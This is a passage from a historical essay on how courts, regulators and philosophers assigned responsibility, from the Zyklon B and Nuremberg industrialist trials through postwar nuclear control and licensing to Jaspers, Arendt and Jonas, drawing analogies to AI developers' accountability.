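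Most of the evidence about what Tesch knew came from his own office. A former bookkeeper, Emil Sehm, testified that in 1942 he had found Tesch's report of a conversation with senior officers. According to the report, the officers told Tesch that burying increasing numbers of Jews after shooting them was unhygienic, and he suggested gassing them as his firm gassed vermin. Sehm made a note of what he had read, then burned it on a friend's advice. A stenographer testified that Tesch had told her about the gassing of human beings and had seemed shocked. Tesch denied it all, and his lawyer asked why such a careful man would leave a state secret in an open file.

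The prosecution also relied on the size of the orders. By early 1944 Auschwitz was receiving nearly two tons of gas a month. The defence answered that it takes far less gas to kill people than to kill insects, so the quantity proved nothing.

The evidence against Weinbacher was weaker, since no conversation or document showed that he knew. But he ran the firm whenever Tesch was away, which could be 200 days a year, and he earned a commission on its profits. The Judge Advocate, who advised the court on the law, summed up the prosecution's contention that the real strength of the case against both men lay in "the general atmosphere and conditions of the firm itself". He also advised that Drosihn could not be guilty, whatever he knew, if he had no power to influence or prevent the deliveries.

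The court convicted Tesch and Weinbacher and acquitted Drosihn. Tesch's lawyer asked for a lighter sentence, saying that the SS had put his client under enormous pressure and would have achieved its aims without him. This replaceability argument did not help. A British hangman executed both men on 16 May 1946, according to Executed Today's *Bruno Tesch and Karl Weinbacher, Zyklon B manufacturers* (2017).

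The report on the case concludes that the laws of war bind anyone in a position to help break them, including civilians doing business. The court gave no reasons for its verdict, so it is unclear how much the court inferred from Weinbacher's position alone. The prosecution had to show that the men knew what a particular customer was doing with the gas, not just that they sold something dangerous. An AI company would be in a similar position if it kept serving a customer it knew to be preparing a massacre, but not if it merely thought its product might one day cause a catastrophe.

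### The Doctors' Trial

The United States went on to hold twelve more trials at Nuremberg. The first was of 23 defendants, most of them doctors, over medical experiments that exposed prisoners to freezing water, low air pressure and infectious diseases. Many of the prisoners died. In August 1947 the judges convicted sixteen defendants and sentenced seven of them to death. Their judgment included ten rules for experiments on human beings, now called the Nuremberg Code. The first rule makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential", and requires that the subject understand the experiment and its dangers. Others limit the risk to what the humanitarian importance of the problem justifies, and oblige the scientist to stop if continuing is likely to cause injury or death. The judges were ruling on experiments on prisoners, so the consent rule extends only by analogy to a technology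 that endangers the public.

### Flick, IG Farben and Krupp

Three of the American trials dealt with industrialists. The Allies had wanted to try Gustav Krupp, the head of Germany's best-known arms company, alongside the Nazi leaders, but he was too old and ill. The later trials relied on Control Council Law No. 10, a version of the Charter for occupied Germany. The law expressly mentioned people who held high positions in financial, industrial or economic life.

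Colonel Mickey Marcus of the US War Department warned a prosecutor that many colleagues were "scared stiff" of accusing businessmen of plotting a war (Lustig, *The Nature of the Nazi State*, 2011). Marcus worried that American manufacturers would refuse to make weapons if joining a rearmament programme could be a crime.

The steel magnate Friedrich Flick and five of his executives stood trial from April to December 1947. The prosecutors accused them of using slave labour, plundering factories in occupied France and the Soviet Union, and taking part in "Aryanization", the forced transfer of Jewish businesses to other Germans. They also accused some of the men of helping to finance the SS. The judges refused to rule on the Aryanization charge because the transfers had happened before the war. They added that using antisemitic pressure to obtain industrial property would not be a crime against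 humanity in any case.

The judges convicted only Flick and his nephew Bernhard Weiss on the slave labour charges, and only over one railway-wagon factory. Weiss had sought a larger production quota and helped secure Russian prisoners of war to meet it, with Flick's knowledge and approval. The judges also convicted Flick of plunder for running a seized steelworks in Lorraine, and Flick and Otto Steinbrinck of supporting the SS. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Nazi War Crimes Trials*, Flick received seven years, Steinbrinck five and Weiss two and a half. The judges acquitted the other three defendants.

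IG Farben was Germany's largest private company and made chemicals, synthetic rubber and fuel. Twenty-three of its directors and senior managers stood trial from August 1947. The prosecutors began with the charge of aggressive war. They described a meeting in Berlin on 20 February 1933 at which Hitler addressed about 25 businessmen. Farben then gave 400,000 marks to the Nazi campaign, the largest contribution of any company there. The prosecutors also showed that Farben had helped make Germany self-sufficient in rubber, oil and nitrates, which an army needs, and that one director, Carl Krauch, had held a senior post in the government's plan to prepare the economy for war.

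The judges required conclusive evidence that each defendant had known of the plan to wage aggressive war and had actively taken part. They found that none of the defendants was a military expert, and that the prosecution had not proved that they knew how far Germany was rearming. The judges considered these men "followers and not leaders", and thought that convicting them would have left no logical place to draw the line between the guilty and the innocent among the German people.

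Josiah DuBois, the chief prosecutor, filled the courtroom with charts of Farben's banks, factories and cartels, which soon irritated the judges. His colleague Emanuel Minskoff had advised him to start with slavery and mass murder. Minskoff thought that otherwise the court would not believe that men like these could be guilty of aggressive war.

Prisoners from Auschwitz worked at a rubber plant that Farben had built beside the camp. The judges called the plant a private project in which Farben's managers had considerable freedom, and they convicted five men, including Krauch, for their part in using forced labour there. They acquitted the rest of the board of that charge. They accepted that all its members knew the company used slave labour on a large scale, and that a committee of plant managers had approved money for barracks for 160,000 foreign workers. But each manager looked after his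 own plant, and the judges would not infer from a vote for the money that he had knowingly approved the crimes.

The judges reasoned similarly about Zyklon B. Farben held a large share in Degesch, the company that controlled the product, and three of the defendants sat on Degesch's supervisory board. The judges found no proof that the three had significant knowledge of how the SS used the gas, or real influence over Degesch's management. The British court had been much more willing to infer from Weinbacher's position what he knew, but he had run a small firm and handled its orders himself.

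The judges convicted 13 of the 23 defendants, most of them for plundering factories in occupied countries. The sentences ranged from one and a half to eight years.

The Krupp trial had twelve defendants, including Gustav's son Alfried, who owned the company by then. *United States v Krupp* summarizes the indictment, which included aggressive war, plunder, and crimes against prisoners of war and slave labourers. The prosecutors argued that Krupp had formed its own plan for a war of conquest in 1919, before Hitler took power. The judges dismissed the aggressive war and conspiracy charges in April 1948 because none of these defendants had had any say in the policy that led to war. One of the judges, William Wilkins, found the evidence against Gustav strong and later wrote that the ruling would have been quite different if Gustav or the firm itself had been on trial.

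The judges were much harsher about plunder and slave labour. They accepted testimony that Alfried Krupp and three other industrialists had sat around a map in May 1940, listening to war news on the radio and sharing out factories in the conquered countries. They found that Krupp's plants had used nearly 70,000 foreign civilian workers, about 23,000 prisoners of war and about 5,000 concentration camp inmates, most of them brought by force. In 1944 the firm employed children as young as six. The judges convicted eleven of the twelve defendants and gave them prison sentences ranging from nearly three years to twelve years. Alfried Krupp received twelve years and lost all his property.

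### Whether the state had left them a choice

The industrialists in all three American trials pleaded necessity. They argued that the government set production quotas, allocated forced labour and would have punished anyone who refused. The Krupp judges quoted the German Criminal Code, which excused people who acted under irresistible force or a threat of immediate danger to life or limb.

The Flick judges accepted the plea for most of the defendants. They wrote that the Reich, "through its hordes of enforcement officials and secret police", was always present and ready to punish any obstruction. The plea failed for Flick and Weiss at the wagon factory because they had asked for more work and helped to get the prisoners. The Krupp judgment, reproduced by the Mazal Library, quotes the Flick judges' explanation that the plant's managers took these steps to keep it near full capacity and not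 out of "compulsion or fear".

The published records of the Nuernberg Military Tribunal show that the Farben judges followed the same reasoning and quoted the Flick decision at length. They thought the government would have treated an executive's open refusal to use slave labour as treasonous sabotage. They therefore excused directors who had accepted workers the state allocated, but not those who had sought out prisoners to work at Auschwitz.

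The Krupp judges rejected the plea completely. They agreed that necessity could be a defence, but found that these defendants had been eager to use concentration camp labour. They also doubted that refusing would have been so dangerous, writing that "the most that any of them had at stake was a job". They held that fear of losing property was no excuse either.

Most of the difference between the verdicts therefore came from how the judges read the facts. They broadly agreed that a manager who took the initiative could not claim that the state had forced him. But Paul Hebert, a judge in the Farben trial, pointed out in his dissent that under this rule a director of a company that used slave labour throughout its factories could go free, as long as somebody else had asked for the workers.

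Hebert would have convicted the whole board. He accepted that Germany was a reign of terror, but he did not think that terror had caused or excused the directors' decisions, because they wanted to meet the production quotas and their will "coincided with the governmental solution". Historians have since found evidence that firms had more freedom than the Flick and Farben judges supposed. Lustig cites Christoph Buchheim and Jonas Scherner, who found that the Nazi state usually offered companies a choice of contracts and seldom forced them to invest. They were writing about investment, though, and refusing forced labour during the war may have been riskier.

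Under any of these approaches, competition from a rival would be a poor excuse. The courts that accepted necessity as a defense were thinking of threats from secret police, and the Krupp judges held that losing a job or a company was not enough to establish it.

### Early release

The industrialists did not stay in prison for long. On 31 January 1951 John McCloy, the American High Commissioner in Germany, immediately freed a third of the remaining Nuremberg prisoners and commuted most of the outstanding death sentences, and the industrialists were among the main beneficiaries. Alfried Krupp got his freedom and his property back, and most of the convicted businessmen returned to their old jobs, as Mouralis told Justice Info. In 1956 Fritz ter Meer, whom the Farben judges had convicted over Auschwitz, became chairman of the supervisory board of Bayer, one of Farben's successor companies.

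Mouralis attributes both the light sentences and the releases to the Cold War. The United States wanted West Germany as an ally and needed German industry to recover. McCloy's decision did not overturn the convictions, so the legal findings stand. But the most powerful defendants lost little, which weakens the argument that these trials deter company leaders.

### Lustig on why most of them escaped

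Lustig accepts that politics mattered, but she also blames a mistake about the nature of the Nazi state. Her account begins with Franz Neumann, a German political scientist who fled to England in 1933 and later worked for American intelligence. In his book *Behemoth* (1942), Neumann argued that Nazi Germany was hardly a state. The party, the army, the civil service and big industry ruled it by bargaining with each other, without any shared law or single chain of command. Neumann helped prepare the main Nuremberg trial, and the American prosecutors based their cases against the industrialists on his view that business was an equal partner in the regime.

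The judges had a more conventional picture, which Lustig calls Leviathan after Thomas Hobbes's book about the all-powerful state. They assumed that the government had complete control and that companies obeyed it. On that assumption, only those who made government policy could be guilty of starting the war, and it was easier to believe that directors had had no choice about forced labour. In the plunder cases, the judges asked mainly whether a sale had been made under government force or the threat of it. Lustig argues that this question missed what was wrong in the occupied countries, where owners had lost the protection of the law and German companies could exploit them freely.

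She thinks the judges made a similar mistake about the companies. They had no theory of how a large corporation makes decisions, so they treated its officers as individuals with separate areas of work. Farben, the most bureaucratic of the three firms, benefited most. In an example of the problem of many hands, the judges divided responsibility the way the firm had divided its work, so they mainly convicted the managers closest to the crimes and acquitted others.

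Lustig thinks the prosecutors and the judges were both wrong to tie business guilt to a company's closeness to political power. In her view, neither could explain what a company owes to people when it does business under a criminal government and follows that government's lead without shaping it. She therefore does not think the judges should simply have adopted Neumann's theory.

Her explanation is more convincing for Farben than for Krupp. The Krupp judges also thought that industrialists had no say in the decision to go to war, yet they convicted nearly every defendant over slave labour. The defendants' eagerness apparently mattered more to them than any theory of the state. The judges may have been right about the decision to go to war. Peter Hayes, a historian of IG Farben whom Lustig cites, found little support for the claim that the company had encouraged or directed the Nazi conquest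 of Europe. He thought it had reacted to Hitler's victories opportunistically and defensively.

### Ferencz on trying executives as well as companies

Benjamin Ferencz was chief prosecutor at another of the American trials, in which judges convicted 22 men of taking part in the murder of over a million people. He gave a simpler explanation for the results against the industrialists in *An International Jurisdiction For Corporate Atrocities* (Ferencz, 2016). He recalled that it was hard to prove that the accused had personally known of atrocities or of the murderous use of products such as poison gas. He added that American judges were not used to seeing prominent, wealthy men accused of complicity in mass murder.

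After the trials, Ferencz led a team of lawyers who sought compensation from German companies for concentration camp survivors. The companies first told him they had not employed such workers. When he produced evidence, they said the government had forced them to use the workers and that conditions had been fine. Some suggested that the work had saved the prisoners from the gas chambers. Mouralis told Justice Info that large-scale payments came only after former forced labourers sued in American courts in the 1990s. In 2000 a group of German companies set up a foundation with government support, and by 2007 it had paid out nearly five billion euros.

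Ferencz wanted companies to pay their victims, but not as a substitute for trying the people in charge. He thought that talk of "corporate atrocities" could be dangerous if it suggested that something other than human beings had committed the crimes. He complained that a large company can now settle a criminal case by paying a penalty in return for a promise of no prosecutions. In his view, this lets the executives who caused the harm or profited from it go free and leaves innocent shareholders to pay.

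The industrialist trials suggest that prosecuting individuals alone does not work well either. The Krupp judges could try only individuals, and they could not try Gustav Krupp, against whom the evidence of planning for war was strongest. In the Farben trial, knowledge of the crimes was spread among so many directors that the judges acquitted most of them over slave labour. Ferencz pointed to a 2014 protocol for an African court that would address this problem. Under it, a company could be guilty even if no single employee knew all the relevant facts, and the people who had taken part could still be prosecuted.

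## Nuclear technology under public control, 1946 to 1975

While the Nuremberg trials were punishing people for harm they had already done, the American government was deciding who could handle nuclear technology. It offered to hand the most dangerous parts to an international agency if other countries did the same. As that offer was failing, Congress made nuclear technology a federal monopoly, and in 1954 it let private companies run reactors under licence.

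### Why inspectors would not be enough

In January 1946 Secretary of State Byrnes asked his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out a policy on international control of atomic energy. Acheson's committee, which included Groves and Conant, brought in a panel of five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large federal power agency. Oppenheimer was the panel's physicist, and the other three were executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies.

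The consultants spent seven weeks on the problem and began by trying to design an inspection system. They concluded unanimously that inspection alone would fail, in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. If each country ran its own plants and only promised not to build bombs, inspectors would have to tell peaceful work from military work, although the two are nearly identical for much of the process. One uranium separation plant might need 300 inspectors. Good scientists would not want a job looking for evidence of bad faith, and inspectors could hardly find a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

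*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would do the dangerous work itself. Atomic Archive reproduces the chapter on the Authority's functions. The Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, do all the mining, and run the refineries. It would also own the separation plants and the large reactors that could make material for bombs. Countries and companies could run small research reactors under licence, and eventually power stations too. The Authority would lease them fuel that it had "denatured", or treated to make it hard to use in a weapon.

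The plan relied on uranium being the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, so an agency that controlled uranium would control everything that depended on it. The plan would also have made violations much easier to prove because, as the consultants wrote, "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". Anyone else who opened a uranium mine would be breaking the rules, whatever they meant to do with the uranium. The prosecutors in the IG Farben trial, by contrast, had to prove what each director knew.

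### The Baruch Plan

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised presidents since the First World War, to present the American proposal to the United Nations. The consultants had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, but Baruch insisted on penalties for violations.

Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946) kept most of the ownership scheme. The Authority would own or manage all nuclear work that could endanger world security, and only it could do research on atomic explosives. Baruch also wanted uranium under the Authority's "dominion", but the exact form of control over mines would depend on the deposit.

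Baruch also wanted governments to treat violations as international crimes, including possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants and running a dangerous project without a licence. He suggested that the United Nations could punish individuals "on the principles applied at Nuremberg", although the main tribunal would not deliver its judgment for another three and a half months. Under his plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect an offender. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system was working.

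Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban the production, possession and use of nuclear weapons, then discuss how to check compliance. He refused to give up the veto. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, called the American plan a device for preserving an atomic monopoly, and it would indeed have left the United States with the only bombs until late in the process.

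Soviet documents suggest that better terms would not have persuaded Stalin. In August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes how a scientific adviser warned in October 1946 that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. About two weeks later Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. Gromyko said decades afterwards that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. The Americans never considered changing their main proposal, according to the U.S. Department of Energy.

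On 30 December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission adopted Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The Soviet Union could still veto them in the Security Council, so the vote achieved nothing.

### What other countries accepted instead

Governments settled for something close to the system that Lilienthal's consultants had rejected. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, helps countries use nuclear energy and sends inspectors to check that they do not divert material to weapons. It does not own their mines or reactors. If a country cheats, the agency can report it to the Security Council, where the permanent members still have the veto that Baruch wanted to suspend.

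The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons came into force in 1970. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 promised not to help others acquire one and to negotiate in good faith about disarmament. The other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Boudreaux and colleagues, reviewed in Hatz (2025), *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, argue that the treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. Many proposals for international control of AI use these institutions as models.

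The consultants were right that countries would evade inspection. India, which never joined the treaty, tested a bomb in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Iraq did join, and inspectors discovered the extent of its secret weapons programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. But President Kennedy feared in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and there are nine today. Inspection has worked better than the consultants expected, though alliances and threats also helped a lot. Baruch's idea of punishing individuals disappeared, and under the treaty states answer for a breach.

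The other early nuclear powers also kept the technology largely in government hands, but this did not prevent accidents or make governments open about them. In September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a Soviet plutonium plant in the Urals, and the Soviet government did not admit it until 1989. The next month a reactor at Windscale that made plutonium for British bombs caught fire, and the authorities destroyed milk from the surrounding farms. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan published only a shortened account of the inquiry. Britain introduced reactor licences in 1959, but exempted the Atomic Energy Authority, the state body that ran Windscale.

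### The government as owner

The U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created the Atomic Energy Commission and gave it ownership of all fissionable material in the country and, except for small research facilities, every plant that could make it. Private owners had to give up any material they had in return for compensation. The commission could not license a new commercial use until Congress had received a report on its likely social, political, economic and international effects and had ninety days to consider it.

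An earlier bill had stalled in the Senate because parts of it seemed to let the military keep its influence indirectly, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Under the final version, the president appointed the five full-time members of the Atomic Energy Commission with the Senate's consent and could remove them for neglect of duty. The commission could make bombs only with the president's consent, which he had to renew every year. A military committee could object to the commission's decisions, and the president settled any dispute.

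This was an improvement on the Manhattan Project because five named people were now in charge and Congress could question them. But the act also imposed heavy penalties for revealing nuclear secrets, so the public could find out little about what the five were doing. Anyone who revealed secrets in order to injure the United States could be executed if the jury recommended it.

People who lived near the bomb tests suffered most from this. The commission exploded about a hundred bombs above ground in Nevada between 1951 and 1962, while assuring people downwind that they were safe. Scientists at the National Cancer Institute later estimated that radioactive iodine from the tests would cause between 11,000 and 212,000 extra cases of thyroid cancer. In the Pacific, a hydrogen bomb test in March 1954 was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted. Its fallout reached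 inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, whose radio operator died that September.

The commission had been the developer, the owner and the safety authority at once. When residents of the states around the Nevada site sued the government, a federal judge found in 1984 that it had negligently failed to warn them. An appeals court overturned the ruling in 1987 because American law protects the government from lawsuits over its policy decisions. In 1990 Congress apologized and offered some victims compensation.

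### The 1954 act and the reactor licence

By 1954 the U.S. government wanted companies to build nuclear power stations, more to compete with the Soviet Union than to meet demand for electricity. Commissioner Thomas Murray warned that the Soviets might win a "nuclear power race", and officials feared for American prestige (Walker and Wellock, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, 2010). The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* ended the government's monopoly on technical information and allowed companies to own reactors. It also left one commission responsible for making weapons, promoting nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards.

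Licensing makes an activity illegal until a public authority has approved it. Under the American law, owning or operating a reactor without a licence is still a crime, with a few exceptions, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Atomic Energy Act (including the Price-Anderson Act)*. An electricity company that wanted to build a reactor in the 1950s had to send the commission a safety analysis covering the site, design, safety features and operating plan. The commission's staff examined the analysis, and then a panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, did its own review.

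The commissioners decided whether to issue a construction permit, though they later delegated most cases to licensing boards. The company had to give them "reasonable assurance" that it could build and run the plant at that site "without undue risk to the health and safety of the public". After getting the permit, the company could not load fuel until it had finished the plant and shown that the plant met all the safety requirements.

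Since 1989 a company has been able to apply for permission to build and operate a reactor in a single application. People who live nearby can ask for a hearing, where the company has the burden of proof. Reactor operators need their own licences. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over licensing in 1975, also stations inspectors at each power plant. They can examine equipment and records but cannot switch off the reactor themselves. The company's licence requires it to shut down the reactor if important safety equipment is out of action for too long, and the NRC can order an immediate shutdown or revoke the licence. In 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

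An applicant for a reactor licence has to prove that the danger is acceptably small, so a company that does not know whether its reactor is safe may not run it. By contrast, ignorance can be a defence to a charge of recklessness, because the prosecutor has to prove that the company's managers knew about a serious danger. Licensing also helps with the problem of many hands, because it establishes in advance which company must answer for the plant and which officials let it operate. Those officials share the blame if the plant turns out to be unsafe.

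This works only if officials are willing to refuse permission. In 1955 another commissioner, Willard Libby, worried that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". The commission let companies start building before they had solved every safety problem, because nobody yet knew the answers and the commission wanted reactors quickly. The chairman of the expert panel told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether the hazard was low enough was "a matter of competent judgment".

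### The reactor near Detroit

In January 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build the first commercial fast breeder reactor, a type that makes more fuel than it uses, on the shore of Lake Erie. The expert panel had doubts about its safety. The commission withheld the panel's report from both its congressional oversight committee and the governor of Michigan (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2025). Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, attended the groundbreaking while the commission was still reviewing the application. The commission then granted a conditional permit.

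Labour unions challenged the permit, and in 1961 the Supreme Court upheld it by seven votes to two. The majority accepted that the commission could leave the final safety decision until the company applied to operate the plant. Justice William Douglas thought this was far too late, because by then the company would have spent millions and no agency would want to be responsible for a useless building. In 1966, three years after the reactor started up, a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted. The accident did not injure anyone.

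Douglas was right about the pressure on regulators, although the accident does not prove that the panel's specific worries were correct. The law had put the burden of proof on the company, and the commission had eased that burden to help the industry.

### Who would pay for an accident

Companies were also reluctant to build reactors because a single accident could bankrupt them. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per plant. In March 1957 the commission sent Congress a study in which the worst accident killed 3,000 people and caused $7 billion in damage, according to an NRC chronology.

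Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that September. It required each company to buy the private insurance, promised up to $500 million more from the government, and capped total liability at the combined $560 million. That would have covered 8% of the damage in the commission's worst case, leaving victims to bear the rest unless Congress chose to help them.

Later changes made the act fairer. Since 1966 companies have had to give up most of their legal defences after a serious accident, which brings the rule close to strict liability. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's contribution with a pool, to which every reactor operator must now contribute if an accident at any plant causes enough damage. The pool and the insurance now total about $16 billion. Liability is still capped, and Congress has promised only to consider what to do if the damage exceeds the cap.

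In 1977 a federal judge in North Carolina ruled the cap unconstitutional, partly because he thought it encouraged companies to be irresponsible about safety. The Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1978, reasoning that the cap did not weaken the licensing rules and that a company whose reactor had an accident would suffer very large losses anyway. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania the following year supported the second point. The insurers paid out roughly $70 million, while cleaning up the reactor cost about a billion dollars. But a company cannot lose more than it owns, so the harm from a much larger disaster would exceed both the insurance and the loss the company had reason to fear.

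### Splitting the commission

Walker and Wellock conclude that the commission's duties were incompatible in a single agency. It prioritized weapons and promotion, which gradually destroyed public confidence in its safety work. President Ford signed a law dividing the commission on 11 October 1974, and the two new agencies opened on 19 January 1975, according to a history published by the NRC (2025). The NRC took over regulating civilian nuclear power. The other agency inherited the research and weapons work and later became part of the Department of Energy.

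Two months later a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a lit candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the sealing around some cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one of the reactors, according to a timeline by the NRC. New rules on fire protection followed. The NRC's poor handling of the accident at Three Mile Island led to a major review of its practices. The plant's owners sued the government because the NRC had not warned them about an earlier incident at a similar reactor. They lost under the same rule that later defeated the fallout victims' claims. The state therefore shares the blame for accidents at plants it licenses, but it does not usually have to help pay for the damage.

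In 1975, the year of the Browns Ferry fire, the NRC published the first full-scale attempt to calculate the probability of reactor accidents. In 1986 it used this kind of calculation to set two safety goals. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than a thousandth of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than a thousandth of the risk from all other causes. NRC staff put these limits at about one in two million a year for prompt death and one in 500,000 a year for cancer. They also use a guideline of one severe core accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. With nearly a hundred reactors running, that would allow about one such accident a century nationwide.

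The goals guide the NRC in writing and applying its rules, so a plant does not automatically lose its licence for missing them. They also depend on engineers having thought of the ways a reactor might fail, and few would have thought of the candle. Still, a public body set the goals openly, after inviting public comment. Compton's reported limit on the risk of destroying the world, three in a million, was six times the yearly risk of prompt death that the NRC considers acceptable for one neighbour of a power station.

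The federal government has recently directed the NRC to make sweeping changes to its licensing rules, according to the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026). The government wants more reactors and wants the NRC to approve them faster.

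## Shared guilt, company officers and crimes of endangering humanity, 1943 to 2021

Licensing settled who could run a reactor, but not how widely to assign blame when a large organization does something terrible or risks doing it. Courts had answered this inconsistently in the trials of industrialists. Three German philosophers who had lived through the Nazi years, at home or in exile, kept working on the question. Meanwhile, American courts had begun convicting company presidents of offences they had not known about. Much later, a few scholars proposed making it an international crime to endanger humanity.

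### Jaspers's four kinds of guilt

The Nazi government forced the philosopher Karl Jaspers, whose wife was Jewish, out of his post at Heidelberg in 1937. He returned to teaching after the war, and in the winter of 1945 to 1946, during the main Nuremberg trial, he lectured on whether the Germans were guilty. The lectures became a short book, *The Question of German Guilt* (1946). Jaspers thought people were using the word "guilt" for four different things, each with its own judge.

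Criminal guilt comes from breaking a clear law, and a court decides it on evidence. All citizens of a state bear political guilt for what their government does, even if they did nothing wrong themselves, because people share responsibility for how they are governed. A German who had always opposed Hitler still had to help pay for the damage, and after a lost war the victors decide how much. Moral guilt covers whatever a person did, even under orders, and includes cowardice and convenient self-deception. People judge their own moral guilt by their conscience, with help from those who care about them.

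Metaphysical guilt comes from failing in solidarity with other human beings, and Jaspers thought only God could judge it. He felt it himself because he had stayed alive when the Nazis took his Jewish friends away. His death would not have helped anyone, but he found this reason for staying alive feeble, though logical.

An engineer at an AI developer who broke no law would mostly have to reckon with moral guilt, including the stories people tell themselves about why their own project is the safe one. An executive would have to do the same, and would also answer to a court if there were a law against what they did. The citizens of a country whose government let companies cause a disaster would owe compensation even if they had voted for strict regulation. In these lectures Jaspers was sorting out guilt for crimes already committed, and he said little about how to judge a danger beforehand.

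### Arendt on cogs and collective guilt

Jaspers denied that a whole people could be criminally or morally guilty. His former student Hannah Arendt, who had fled Germany in 1933, thought that accusing a whole people protected the guilty. She wrote in a 1968 essay on collective responsibility, "Where all are guilty, nobody is." Germans who had done nothing wrong were confessing to guilt after the war, which made it harder to identify those who had committed the crimes.

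In 1961 Arendt went to Jerusalem to report on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who had organized the deportation of Jews to the death camps. *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963) portrays him as an ambitious official who never considered his actions from anyone else's point of view. She called this "the banality of evil". She was probably wrong about Eichmann. The historian Bettina Stangneth later studied the interviews he gave while hiding in Argentina, and they show a committed antisemite who was proud of his work. But people who concentrate on their own task do cause plenty of harm, and Arendt's description may fit a modern company better than it fits Eichmann.

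Eichmann had used a version of the replaceability argument, saying that he was a small cog and that almost anyone could have taken his place. Arendt answered that a court tries a person, and can ask him why he became a cog and why he stayed one. She also disliked the word "obedience" for adults, because an adult who carries out an organization's orders, unlike a child, is supporting it. By this reasoning, an engineer who believed a project was dangerously reckless and kept working on it would be supporting it, even if they criticized it in private.

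The judges who tried Eichmann in Jerusalem held that responsibility generally increases with distance from the person who does the killing. The judges in the IG Farben trial had mostly convicted the managers closest to the crimes. The Jerusalem judges were describing organizers of mass murder, so their remark does not automatically apply to every chief executive, but it helps correct the idea that senior people are too remote to blame.

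Arendt used the word "guilt" only for what individuals do. She saw collective responsibility as political, arising from membership in a group that one cannot simply leave, such as a nation. She contrasted this with a business partnership, which a partner can dissolve at will. Employees of an AI company would therefore not share responsibility just because they worked there, though each would answer for their own contribution. Citizens would share it, but Arendt accepted complete powerlessness as an excuse, and most of the people a catastrophe would kill have no vote in the countries where the developers operate.

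### Jonas on gambling with everyone

Hans Jonas, a friend of Arendt's since their student days, also left Germany in 1933. His mother was murdered at Auschwitz. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) he argued that earlier ethics had dealt with neighbours and the near future because human power did not reach much further. But modern technology can change the conditions of life for people who do not exist yet. Jonas thought such people could not have rights, and they cannot return a favour. He modelled our duty to them on a parent's duty to a newborn baby, who also gives nothing in return.

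One of the central questions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* is whether the living can have duties of justice to future people. Jonas did not need to settle it, because he thought the basic duty was to make sure that there would be people at all. He asked everyone to act so that the effects of their actions are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life".

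Two practical rules follow from Jonas's argument. When forecasts about a technology conflict, decision-makers should give more weight to the more pessimistic one, because the technology develops faster than anyone's knowledge of its effects. And nobody may gamble with humanity's existence. Jonas allowed that a statesman might stake a nation's future in war to prevent a supreme evil, but not for the sake of progress, because people can live without improvements.

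Jaspers had been less absolute in his 1958 book on the atomic bomb. He wrote that nuclear war would take away life, while totalitarian rule would take away a life worth living, and he would not rule out risking nuclear war to avoid totalitarian rule. Compton, who reportedly preferred slavery under the Nazis to any real risk of ending mankind, was closer to Jonas.

The disagreement between Jonas and Jaspers also applies to AI. On Jonas's view, an executive could not justify a risk of extinction by pointing to cures for cancer. The argument that a dictatorship will otherwise build the technology first is harder to dismiss, and Jaspers might have accepted it. Jonas thought people had a duty to find out about distant effects and imagine them vividly, which engineers are well placed to do. But he aimed his principle mainly at public policy, because the danger comes from what many people do together.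 That leaves much of the work of preventing it to citizens and the politicians they elect.

His rule against gambling is hard to apply. Someone can always imagine how a new technology might lead to extinction, so if the rule covered every conceivable danger, it would forbid almost anything new. If it covers only serious dangers, somebody has to decide which ones are serious.

### Convicting the president of the company

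Criminal law normally follows Arendt's principle that a person can be guilty only of something they did. The American responsible corporate officer doctrine is close to an exception, because it allows a court to convict a senior manager who had the power to prevent a violation and did not.

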